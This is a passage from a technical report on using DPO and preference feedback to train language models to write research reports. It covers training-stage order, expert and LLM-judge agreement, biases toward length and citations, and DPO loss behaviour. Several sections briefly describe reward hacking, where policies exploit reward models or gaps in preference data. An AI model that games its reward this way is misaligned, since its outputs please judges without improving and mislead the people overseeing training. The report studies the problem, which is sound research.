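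A program can check IFEval's constraints, so IFEval is a poor test of whether DPO is the right way to train tone. Hong and colleagues also ran each version only once. The clearest result is that a policy obeys hard constraints better when a verifier trains it on them directly. If a report must cite at least five sources, a developer should count the citations rather than rely on readers' preferences to teach the policy to include them.

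### What chat training did to maths

Reports need both good judgement and correct arithmetic, so it matters whether training for one harms the other. Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on one task and tested them on the other as well, then trained three more on both tasks. All the runs used online DPO, and GPT-4o judged the chat answers.

| Trained on | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
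| Neither (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, while the model's AlpacaEval win rate nearly doubled. Anyone who looked only at the win rate would have missed the drop in maths. Training on maths alone, by contrast, raised both chat scores slightly. The researchers describe this as no transfer, although the 7-point gain on Arena-Hard exceeds its margin of error.

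The paper does not establish why chat training hurt maths. The policy may have lost some reasoning ability, or it may have adopted a style that made its final answers harder for the checking program to find. Either would be a concern for reports. Report B on Eastmere's free buses had the better argument but a wrong percentage. A policy trained only on readers' preferences could produce more reports like it if its arithmetic declined in the same way.

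The order of training made a large difference. When maths came second, the model kept most of the benefit on maths and its chat scores rose further. The researchers suggest that the chat scores rose because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include some maths and coding questions. When chat came second, the model's maths scores fell well below their level before the maths training. Its AlpacaEval win rate of 78.8 was the highest of all, but it had also trained on far more chat prompts than the chat-only model, so the earlier maths training may not be the cause.

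Training with maths and chat prompts in every batch avoided the trade-off. The model did nearly as well on maths as the specialist and slightly better on chat. The verifier scored its maths answers, the reward model scored its chat answers, and DPO used pairs from both without special handling.

Using a model's opinion as the reward doesn't always harm maths performance. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used GRPO with scores from a learned verifier, a language model that grades how well an answer meets its instructions. This improved instruction-following without hurting maths, whereas SFT on a stronger model's answers did hurt it. Instruction-following is easier to judge than the quality of a chat reply, which may have left the policy less room to go wrong.

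### How published pipelines order the stages

Most developers who describe their training use several stages, and they disagree about where to use preferences. The table compares four pipelines. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the Allen Institute for AI, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, respectively.

| Pipeline | Order of stages | Use of DPO | Opinions as rewards in reinforcement learning |
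|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes, with pairs labelled by an LLM judge | No |
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Yes, with pairs from a strong and a weak model | An LLM judge scores chat answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT, reinforcement learning | No | Reward models, in the last stage only |
| Kimi K2 | SFT, reinforcement learning | No | The model compares its own outputs in pairs |

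SFT comes first because reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy already does some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a model that was learning to search. At first every search query was malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred good examples, some attempts succeeded and reinforcement learning began to work. The guide also notes that developers working on verifiable tasks often skip preference training.

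#### Olmo 3: preferences before reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually detailed argument for putting DPO in the middle. The researchers used DPO to improve reasoning, which is unconventional. For each prompt, they took the chosen output from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. These labels come from neither a verifier nor a judgement of the two texts, and any one of them could be wrong.

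Imitating the chosen outputs with SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same chosen outputs, with the weak model's answers as the rejected outputs, raised it to 72.9. The researchers conclude that a policy can learn from the difference between two outputs even when imitating the better one no longer helps.

They then compared different sequences of stages on the same ten benchmarks:

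| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from one evaluation run, so the smaller differences could be noise. When allowed up to 32 attempts at a competition problem, the version trained with DPO also solved more problems than the one with SFT alone. This could explain why DPO makes a better starting point for reinforcement learning, since it provides more successes to reward.

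The strong-and-weak recipe may not work everywhere. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) rebuilt a mixed preference dataset with outputs from one stronger and one weaker Qwen3 model, and found that training on the new pairs often gave worse results than training on the originals. Olmo 3 Instruct, the non-reasoning version, adds pairs labelled by an LLM judge to the strong-and-weak ones, and *Olmo 3* reports that the two kinds of data complement each other. For reports, the strong-and-weak method would save experts a lot of time, but it teaches the policy whatever distinguishes the two models, including differences in style.

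Reinforcement learning's heavy use of compute is another reason to do as much training as possible before it. During reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, 20 machines only generated outputs while 8 updated the model. Offline DPO requires generating the outputs only once.

The last stage of Olmo 3's training combines RLVR with scores from an LLM judge. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, and the judge scores the answers to these from 0 to 1, for some prompts by comparing them with a reference answer. The researchers included chat partly because training on checkable instructions alone made chat scores fall. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, mixing the two kept scores high on both. Mixing also produced lower rewards during training than specialised runs did, with no loss on the benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that mixing limits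 reward hacking.

Mixing didn't fully protect the larger model. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. When the team later extended training to 2,300 steps, the win rate fell back to its SFT level of 69.1. Over the same period, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4 to 68.1. The win rate can't show whether the model became slightly worse at conversation or lost some of the stylistic habits that raise its score with an LLM judge.

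#### DeepSeek-R1: preferences at the end

DeepSeek kept preferences out of the early stages of training because of the risk of reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind the model, quotes the team's finding that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek therefore trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, using only rules that checked the answer and the format.

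R1 itself began with SFT on thousands of worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, again with rule-based rewards. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the team then collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, keeping only those with correct answers, and 200,000 non-reasoning samples for a second round of SFT. The team added reward models for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based rewards only in the final round of GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that adding them was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning more robust.

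Even so, an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking with the preference-based helpfulness model and links it to worse performance on complex reasoning. BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑R1’s Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover*, a secondary account, reports that the team used the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps to avoid this. If that is right, their main protection was to stop training before the policy could learn to exploit many of the reward model's weaknesses. According to *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a set of reading notes, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores still rose during this short final stage, more than any others, while maths and code scores barely changed.

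Other developers have adopted this order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that Alibaba followed the R1 recipe to train its larger Qwen 3 models.

#### Newer variations

Kimi K2's training needs no separate preference stage, because comparisons supply some of the rewards in reinforcement learning. On open-ended tasks, the model compares its own outputs in pairs against written rubrics. It is also trained to judge on tasks with verifiable answers, which should help keep its judgements accurate. However, skill at judging maths may not carry over to judging essays.

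*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that first learns by imitating a larger one, then goes through one round of offline DPO, and then alternates between reinforcement learning and short rounds of SFT. The developers added the SFT rounds because reinforcement learning became unstable at the fast learning rate they wanted to use. After a round of SFT, they averaged the model's parameters from before and after it to keep what the model had learned from reinforcement learning. Alternating fixed the instability and had little to do with whether the feedback was verifiable.

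These results suggest that the last training stage has a strong influence and can undo earlier ones, though they don't point to a single best order. Chat training erased the maths gains of Lanchantin and colleagues' model, and long reinforcement learning erased the improvement in Olmo 3 Think's chat score. R1's final stage did little damage to maths, perhaps because it was short and kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning alongside the preference rewards. None of these experiments involved research reports, but a developer who trains a model to write reports using readers' comparisons still has good reason to include checkable tasks, such as recalculating percentages and confirming citations, in the same training run, and to measure performance on them separately from the win rate.

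## How reliable are comparisons of reports?

Experts who compare two research reports of similar quality pick the same one about 70 per cent of the time. Automatic judges agree with the majority of experts on about 60 per cent of such pairs, or 66 per cent after training on the experts' earlier choices. These figures do not measure how often the preferred report is more accurate, and the evidence suggests that preference and accuracy are only weakly linked.

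### How often experts agree

Lv and colleagues collected a dataset of 5,651 pairs of reports, which were compared by sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree. At least three experts judged each pair independently, without the option of a tie, and the majority decided the label. The experts were told to read both reports in full before judging, with a suggested time of 10 to 15 minutes per pair. At that pace, judging the whole dataset would take roughly 3,500 hours.

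Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. That sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree half of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With observed agreement of 0.714 and chance agreement of 0.5, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.428. This matches the value Lv and colleagues report for Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges. By a common convention, it counts as moderate agreement.

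Kappa was higher for law (0.503) and for science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). By the same formula, these values correspond to two experts agreeing on about 75 per cent of pairs in law and 67 per cent in the arts.

Lv and colleagues wanted difficult comparisons, so they kept only the two best reports for each question, which probably lowered agreement. Training the experts probably raised it. Each expert had to match the researchers' choices on at least 80 per cent of 20 practice pairs, and had to stop for retraining if they later fell below 80 per cent on hidden test pairs. The guidelines also told experts to decide close choices by fit to the question first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence. Readers without this training might agree less often.

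Agreement also depends heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank six systems' reports on computer science questions. Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0 per cent of pairs of reports, but this counted a tie from one expert and a preference from the other as a disagreement. They report that half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9 per cent. That can't be right, since half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5 per cent. Full credit would fit the reported figure better.

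When Hwang and colleagues looked at only three systems, one good, one middling and one poor, agreement rose substantially. An agreement rate therefore depends as much on the pairs being compared as on the people judging them, and a developer can't assume that the rate from one dataset will hold for another.

Experts disagree partly because they want different things from a report. Hwang and colleagues also had experts rate each report's relevance, coverage and citations separately. One expert's overall rankings followed their ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. Only three experts judged each pair, so the majority label can depend on which three they were.

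### How often automatic judges match the experts

Lv and colleagues tested several automatic judges on pairs set aside from training. The table shows how often each judge picked the report that most of the experts preferred.

| Method | Match with the majority label |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 comparing the two reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 scoring each report separately | 60.3% |
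| A rubric for each question, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| A rubric for each question, written by a model trained on the experts' choices | 65.7% |

The test set was a tenth of the data, about 565 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. The general rubric did no better than chance, and the three GPT-5 methods performed about equally well. A general rubric probably fails because both reports in a pair have already passed the filtering. If both have clear sections, sources and a conclusion, a checklist of those features can't show which is better.

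The trained model's lead shows that a model can learn a particular group's standards from comparisons, which is useful to a developer who wants those standards, but not that the trained model is a better judge of reports in general. It learned from the same 16 experts whose choices it then had to predict, and those experts had all followed the same guidelines. GPT-5 was not given the guidelines' order of priorities. Its prompt for direct comparison listed accuracy, creativity and level of detail, among other things, so its criteria were somewhat different.

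Newer judges are also inconsistent. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. The judges scored each research report separately, and the researchers checked whether the scores ranked pairs of reports as experts had. On one set of 200 Chinese reports, GPT-5.2 matched the experts on 47.3 per cent of pairs without a rubric and 71.0 per cent with one. On a new set of 640 reports, the figures were 35.5 and 44.3 per cent. Scores below 50 per cent are not necessarily worse than guessing, because a judge also had to reproduce the experts' ties and was marked wrong if it gave two reports the same score when the experts preferred one.

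A rubric can make an LLM judge more accurate on one aspect of a text and less accurate on another. When GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys, a rubric raised its accuracy on structure from 41.9 to 71.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy on content from 32.9 to 20.3 per cent. A developer who plans to label training pairs with an LLM judge should therefore first test it on the kind of report it will label, with the same prompt.

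A judge's reliability also depends on whether it ranks systems or labels single pairs. Hwang and colleagues compared an LLM-based benchmark's scores with experts' preferences using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau was 0.40 for whole systems but only 0.25 for individual comparisons. Averaging over many reports removes some of the noise, so a judge that is good enough for a leaderboard may still produce poor labels for DPO.

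### Is 71 per cent a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues' best model, which scores 65.7 per cent, may be further from the limit than they suggest. They argue that no model trained on their labels can be expected to do much better than 71.4 per cent, because the experts themselves disagree on the rest. But that figure is how often one expert matches another, while the test compares the model with the majority of three experts, which is usually a steadier target than a single opinion. How much steadier depends on how the disagreements are spread across the pairs.

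Suppose first that some pairs are so clear that every expert makes the same choice, and that the experts choose at random on all the others. Let c be the share of clear pairs. Two experts agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest:

c + (1 − c)/2 = 0.714, so c = 0.428

A perfect judge, one that always knows which report most experts would prefer, gets the clear pairs right. On the others there is nothing to know, so it matches the majority half of the time:

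0.428 + 0.572/2 = 0.714

In this case Lv and colleagues are right, and the ceiling is 71.4 per cent.

Now suppose that every pair is equally hard, and that each expert independently picks the better report with probability p, where "better" means the one that most experts would prefer. Two experts agree if both pick it or both miss it:

p<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> = 0.714, so p = 0.827

The majority picks the better report if all three experts do, or if exactly two of them do:

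p<sup>3</sup> + 3p<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) = 0.566 + 0.355 = 0.921

A perfect judge would now match the majority label 92 per cent of the time.

If experts judge independently, any mixture of easy and hard pairs that produces 71.4 per cent agreement gives a ceiling between these two figures, so the ceiling is at least 71.4 per cent. The trained model has covered 73 per cent of the distance from chance to the lower ceiling, but only 37 per cent of the distance to the higher one.

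Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs, but this doesn't distinguish between the two scenarios. With three votes and two options, the rate of agreement between two experts determines the share of unanimous pairs, so both scenarios predict about 57 per cent. A fourth opinion on the pairs that split two to one would be more informative. The fourth expert would join the majority half of the time if the experts were guessing on those pairs, and 71 per cent of the time if all pairs are equally hard. A hundred such pairs would be enough to tell these two extremes apart. The truth is probably somewhere between them, since some pairs of reports must be closer in quality than others.

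The answer matters for training as well as evaluation. In the first scenario, 57 per cent of the labels are pure noise, and a developer would benefit from finding and dropping those pairs. In the second, only 8 per cent of the majority labels favour the less popular report, and every pair is worth keeping.

### Length, formatting and citations

Both ceilings concern which report experts prefer. If the experts share a bias, it raises their agreement and makes the labels look more reliable. Lv and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the names of the models, randomising which report appeared first, and warning experts not to reward length, headings and bold type, or the number of citations. Their list of seven biases does not include a confident tone, so a reader who followed it could still prefer Report A on Eastmere's free buses for its firm conclusion.

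Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, measured several of these influences in comparisons of answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena collection, made by researchers, and 169 from the ResearchQA collection, made by PhD-level annotators. For each feature, they estimated by how many percentage points the chance of choosing an answer changes when its lead over the other answer on that feature grows by one standard deviation, with the other features held constant.

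| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Diversity of the cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

These are correlations, so they need to be interpreted with care. For example, longer answers did much better in ResearchQA but no better in SciArena. All of the ResearchQA pairs compare the same two models, so the apparent effect of length there may partly be due to some other difference between them.

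LLM judges favoured longer answers more consistently. On ResearchQA, three of the four judges that Hou and colleagues tested showed a significant preference for them, of 6 to 11 points. Adding an instruction not to favour length left at least 97 per cent of decisions on SciArena unchanged. The prompt that Lv and colleagues gave GPT-5 for direct comparisons contained a similar instruction, which may have had as little effect. The fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, was the only one trained specifically as a reward model, and it showed no clear preference for length. On SciArena, however, it penalised additional citations far more heavily than people did. Training a judge may therefore remove one bias and leave or create another.

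Research reports are usually much longer than these answers and vary more in length. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge reports that averaged 5,000 to 7,000 tokens for some systems and over 9,000 for another. It suggests that the judge may have been biased when assessing the much longer reports.

How people respond to citations seems to depend on who they are. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chat models with web search, found that users prefer answers with more references. The researchers in Hou and colleagues' data preferred fewer references when the diversity of sources was held constant. This may be because researchers dislike seeing the same paper cited repeatedly, while ordinary users take many references as a sign of care.

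Hou and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges notice bad references. They corrupted an answer's reference list and left its text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles made every judge less likely to choose the answer, by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each link led to the wrong paper, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two judges. The judges could not open the links. They also penalised random wrong years in the past more than years in the future, even though a future publication year is obviously wrong. This makes it doubtful that they checked whether the references were valid.

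Formatting can be hard to separate from quality, even for experts. Hwang and colleagues converted all reports to one format so that appearance would not influence the rankings. The experts ranked reports from one system, Elicit, consistently lower than the automatic scores did. The researchers suspect that the conversion had spoiled Elicit's intended formatting. Without Elicit, the correlation between the experts' ranking of systems and the automatic ranking rose from 0.40 to 0.70.

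The effect of the order in which two reports are shown is easier to deal with. Chen and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels any steady preference for the first or second position. A developer who labels pairs for DPO can do the same, and can drop the pairs for which the judge picks a different report when the order is reversed.

### Does the preferred report have better facts?

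Lv and colleagues' labels can provide little evidence about this, because their filter removed reports with evident errors before any expert compared them. The remaining errors were ones reviewers had missed. If a model had invented the 3 per cent fall in Westmere's traffic, Report B would still look more careful than Report A, and an expert could discover the invention only by looking for the traffic counts.

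Experts are bad at finding such errors. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports on the specialists' own questions, in fields where they had published. The researchers included some hidden test claims with known answers. Most of these were sentences from real reports, altered to contain an error such as a reversed cause and effect. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that part of their pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly. About four fifths of these claims were false, so somebody who rejected them all would have scored about 80 per cent. The specialists must therefore have accepted many false claims.

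When the specialists later reviewed evidence gathered by AI fact-checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent over three rounds. They could find the errors, but this took more searching than they had done alone. Huang and colleagues note that checking one claim can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds. An expert who spends 10 to 15 minutes on two whole reports can check very few claims.

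Unsupported claims are also common in reports that nobody has tampered with. After excluding the planted errors, Huang and colleagues found that 27 per cent of the claims in their test set lacked support. They chose important and risky claims, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower.

Experts notice some problems with sources. In Hou and colleagues' data, they penalised citations that didn't match the reference list, which a reader can see without opening the sources. It is harder to see whether a source supports the claim attached to it, and this is less closely connected with preference. Hwang and colleagues used an LLM judge to score how often each report's citations supported its claims. Experts preferred the report with the better citation score in only about 42 per cent of comparisons, or 59 per cent where they agreed with one another. Chance would give less than 50 per cent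 because ties were possible. The citation scores also contained errors. The judge and the experts agreed on 69 to 75 per cent of the claims that both assessed, so the true connection may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest.

Reports that cover more ground are not always more accurate or more popular. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research scored highest for comprehensiveness and had by far the most citations counted as effective, about 111 per report. But a clearly smaller share of its citations were accurate than of those from Perplexity's system. A judge who rewards breadth could easily choose the report with more unsupported claims.

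*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) describes an entry to an annual evaluation of search systems. People preferred answers from a cheaper system to those from one that covered more of the required information. The preferred answers were easier to read on all 17 topics, while length was not clearly associated with the preference. Readability may explain the result, but in a second batch people favoured the other system, though the difference was not statistically significant.

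The most direct test would be to ask experts to choose between two reports and then audit every claim in both, but none of these studies did this. The expert time required is a serious obstacle. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours of expert work to check 944 claims from 20 reports. At that rate, auditing a similar sample of claims from both reports in 100 pairs would take about 4,000 hours, roughly as long as Lv and colleagues' experts would have needed to compare all 5,651 pairs.

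## How can DPO be applied to reports, and where does it fall short?

A developer can apply DPO to reports by having a model write several reports on each question, asking a judge to compare them, and training the model on the resulting pairs. Published results are mixed. One system's answers became clearer and more insightful according to an LLM judge, but barely more factual. Another system's reports hardly changed, and in one other case DPO lowered the score by about a third. Many of the difficulties come from the length of reports, because one label covers thousands of tokens and the loss doesn't identify which of them led to the judge's preference.

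### A complete procedure

These steps combine practices from several published systems, none of which follows all of them.

1. Choose questions that resemble the ones users will ask and that are hard enough for the model's reports to differ in quality. If all the reports are equally good, the judge has nothing to choose between.
2. Sample several reports on each question from the current policy. Its own reports contain the habits that training should encourage or correct, and a larger sample usually covers a wider range of quality.
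3. Have the judge compare the reports in pairs, in both orders, to reveal any preference for the first or second position. This soon becomes expensive, since 4 reports need 12 comparisons and 20 reports need 380. Scoring 20 reports separately takes only 20 judgements, and GPT-5 was about equally accurate either way on Lv and colleagues' pairs.
4. Drop ties and any pair for which the verdict changes with the order. Such a verdict says little about the reports, but DPO would give it as much weight as any other.
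5. Form pairs from what is left, for example by matching the report with the most wins against the one with the fewest. A wide gap makes a wrong label less likely, but an easy comparison may teach less. Lv and colleagues kept close pairs for that reason, although they were training a model to write rubrics.
6. Train briefly with DPO, using the policy that wrote the reports as the reference model. The pairs become outdated as the policy changes.
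7. Sample new reports from the trained policy and repeat.

Replacing the reference model in every round weakens the KL penalty, so extra rounds let the policy move further towards the judge's preferences, including its biases. If the judge's hidden scores r stay the same, each round's optimum multiplies each report's probability by a factor proportional to e<sup>r/β</sup>. After two rounds the factor is proportional to e<sup>2r/β</sup>, so two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimal policy as one round at β = 0.05.

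### One round of training on long answers

*An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) describes one round of DPO in unusual detail. The team's system, a winner in a competition at NeurIPS 2025, searches the web and writes long answers with citations. They sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and OpenAI's model o3-mini scored the answers for clarity, insight and, on half of the questions, factuality. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, breaking ties in favour of the answer that had used more searches. They removed answers with formatting errors and kept only pairs with a large enough gap in score.

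The table compares the answers in the training pairs with the model's answers to 100 new questions. The researchers scored both sets of answers in the same way.

| Measure | Rejected answers | Chosen answers | New answers before training | New answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.93 | 8.13 | 6.71 | 8.18 |
| Insight | 4.78 | 7.06 | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| Factuality | 38.9 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 44.3 |

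After training, a single answer scored about as well for clarity as the best of 20 had before, and somewhat better for insight. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Factuality improved much less, by 0.9 points according to the paper's table and 0.41 according to its text. This measure compares answers with key points from web pages users clicked on. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the clicks were a noisy signal and that too few training questions had them. It may also be easier to learn a clear style, which works for any question, than to learn how to find the key points of a new one.

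The same judge produced the training pairs and the final scores, so these gains partly reflect how well the policy learned o3-mini's preferences. The number of answers with badly formatted citations also rose, from 6 to 9 in 100. This could be chance, but if the filter removed such answers from both sides of the pairs, the policy had no examples from which to learn that badly formatted citations make an answer worse.

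More encouragingly for anyone who has to pay for labels, raising the required gap in score cut the dataset from 983 pairs to 341 with little effect on the three quality scores.

### WebThinker

*WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a system that answers hard questions and writes reports. Its main model, QwQ-32B, decides what to search for, which links to follow, and when to draft, check or edit a section. A separate assistant model writes the text of the report, following the main model's instructions. Each preference pair consists of two *trajectories* for the same task. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including all its reasoning and tool calls.

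To build the pairs, Li and colleagues started from about 3,000 questions and discarded those that QwQ-32B could answer without searching. They sampled three trajectories for each remaining question and ranked them by three rules, in order of priority:

1. A trajectory with a correct answer beats one with a wrong answer, and one with a better report beats one with a worse report.
2. If both answers are correct, the trajectory with fewer tool calls wins.
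3. If both answers are correct and the number of tool calls is the same, the shorter trajectory wins, provided that the difference in length is large enough.

As written, the second and third rules apply only to questions with a correct answer. This restriction is sensible because extra searches may improve a report. By contrast, Yamada and colleagues' rule for ties favours more searches.

Li and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO, sampling new trajectories and replacing the reference model each time. The table shows average accuracy on four problem-solving benchmarks and the average score that two LLM judges gave to reports on 30 questions.

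| Version | Problem-solving | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.1 | 8.0 |
| Offline DPO | 43.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO | 45.4 | 8.1 |

DPO improved problem-solving but made almost no difference to reports. Thoroughness rose from 8.2 to 8.4, completeness fell from 8.4 to 8.3, and factuality stayed at 7.7. Removing the system's ability to draft a report while it searched lowered the average to 6.6. The design of the system therefore mattered much more than DPO.

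Li and colleagues take the small change as a sign that the untrained system was already highly effective. Another likely reason is that DPO trained only the main model and not the assistant that wrote the prose. DPO could improve a report's plan and evidence, but the wording and much of the argument depended on the assistant, which stayed the same. WebThinker is therefore weak evidence about what DPO does to a model that writes reports itself.

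### One label for thousands of tokens

DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen report with the same weight, and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one. Suppose a judge prefers Report B to Report A on Eastmere's free buses because Report B compares the town with Westmere. The two reports are identical up to the words "a rise of", so the pushes on this shared opening cancel exactly. Report A then gives the correct figure of 30 per cent and Report B gives the wrong figure of 23 per cent, so DPO makes the wrong figure more likely.

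Over many pairs, such accidents can average out, as long as chosen reports don't contain more wrong percentages than rejected ones. But longer reports have more of them to average out. If the judgement on a 4,000-token report depends on one paragraph of 100 tokens, the other 97.5 per cent of the tokens add mostly noise.

In *Deep-Reporter*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) attribute poor results with DPO to this problem. They trained models to write reports that combine text and images, using 8,000 recorded examples of a stronger model doing the same work. SFT trained models to imitate these examples, and DPO used them as preference data. Automatic judges scored the final reports against expert-edited reference reports.

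| Model | No training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.7 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.2 | 37.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 34.8 | 8.1 |

Ye and colleagues point out that choosing and placing an image takes only a few tokens in a long trajectory. SFT trains the model on each of these tokens directly, while DPO provides one signal for the whole trajectory. This may explain why Qwen3-8B, which used 0.7 images per report before training, used 9.8 after SFT but only 0.8 after DPO.

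However, a weak signal should leave a model roughly where it started, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B lost almost 9 points. The way the researchers built the pairs may be partly responsible. If they paired the stronger model's work with a weaker model's, for example, the policy could have learned other differences between the two without learning to use images.

Comparing smaller parts of a report would make it clearer what the judge is responding to. A developer could keep the report the same up to a certain section, sample two versions of that section, and train only on the tokens that differ. For Eastmere, the judge would compare two conclusions drawn from the same figures, so the botched percentage would not affect its choice. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) applies this idea to agents that must decide whether to use a skill, a stored set of instructions. It makes the model continue from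 the same point with and without the skill, ranks the results, and limits the DPO loss to the first few turns after the split. It combines these pairs with comparisons of whole attempts.

That is evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that the method improves reports. The method would also need more comparisons, at least ten for a report with ten sections, and a judge who sees only one section could miss that it repeats or contradicts another. A developer would probably still need some comparisons of whole reports.

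### How length affects the loss

The log-probability of a report is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a longer report contributes more terms to the DPO margin. Suppose the chosen report has 6,000 tokens, the rejected one has 2,000, and β is 0.1. If training makes every token in both reports 0.5 per cent more likely, their log-probabilities rise by about 30 and 10. The margin grows by 0.1 × (30 − 10) = 2, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the policy has learned nothing about why the judge preferred the first report. If the chosen report is the shorter one, making every token 0.5 per cent less likely has the same effect.

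Real training doesn't change every token equally, but the example shows how a difference in length can lower the loss without improving quality. A *length-normalised* loss divides each report's sum by its number of tokens, so an equal change to every token cancels out. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), a study of models that invent tool calls, includes this as an option in its DPO loss but doesn't test its effect.

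Normalisation requires a much larger β to produce the same margin, because averages per token are much smaller than sums. The original derivation also no longer applies, because its KL penalty concerns the probability of the whole text. If the judge favours long reports, that bias is in the labels, and no change to the loss will remove it. Pairing reports of similar length would address both this bias and the length effect that normalisation is meant to correct, but it would mean discarding some comparisons.

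### When the chosen report becomes less likely

DPO can widen the margin even while the chosen report's probability falls. Suppose its log-probability falls by 20 and the rejected report's falls by 60. At β = 0.1 the margin is 4 and the loss is only 0.02, but the policy is about 500 million times less likely to write the chosen report. Over 4,000 tokens, each token's probability falls by only about half a per cent on average, so the fall may be harmless in itself. The danger is that the lost probability goes to texts that no judge has seen.

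*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) traces the problem to the fact that the loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected texts. The log-probabilities of both texts tend to fall as training disturbs what the model learned earlier. Once the margin is wide, the pair has almost no weight in the update, so nothing pushes them back up. The policy may then write unusual texts that exploit gaps in the preference data, which is a form of reward hacking that can occur without a reward model.

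A common remedy adds an SFT loss on the chosen output:

total loss = DPO loss + λ × SFT loss on the chosen output

The second term rewards the policy for keeping the chosen output likely, and λ sets its weight. *MiroThinker* (2025) and *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), which describe successive versions of an open research agent, both use this combination. The earlier paper gives stability and consistent behaviour as its reasons, but these reasons are not evidence that the term helps. That paper also chose pairs mainly by whether the final answer was correct. The drawback for reports is that the added term teaches the policy to imitate everything in the chosen report, including the wrong percentage in Report B, even though the judge said only that it was the better of two.

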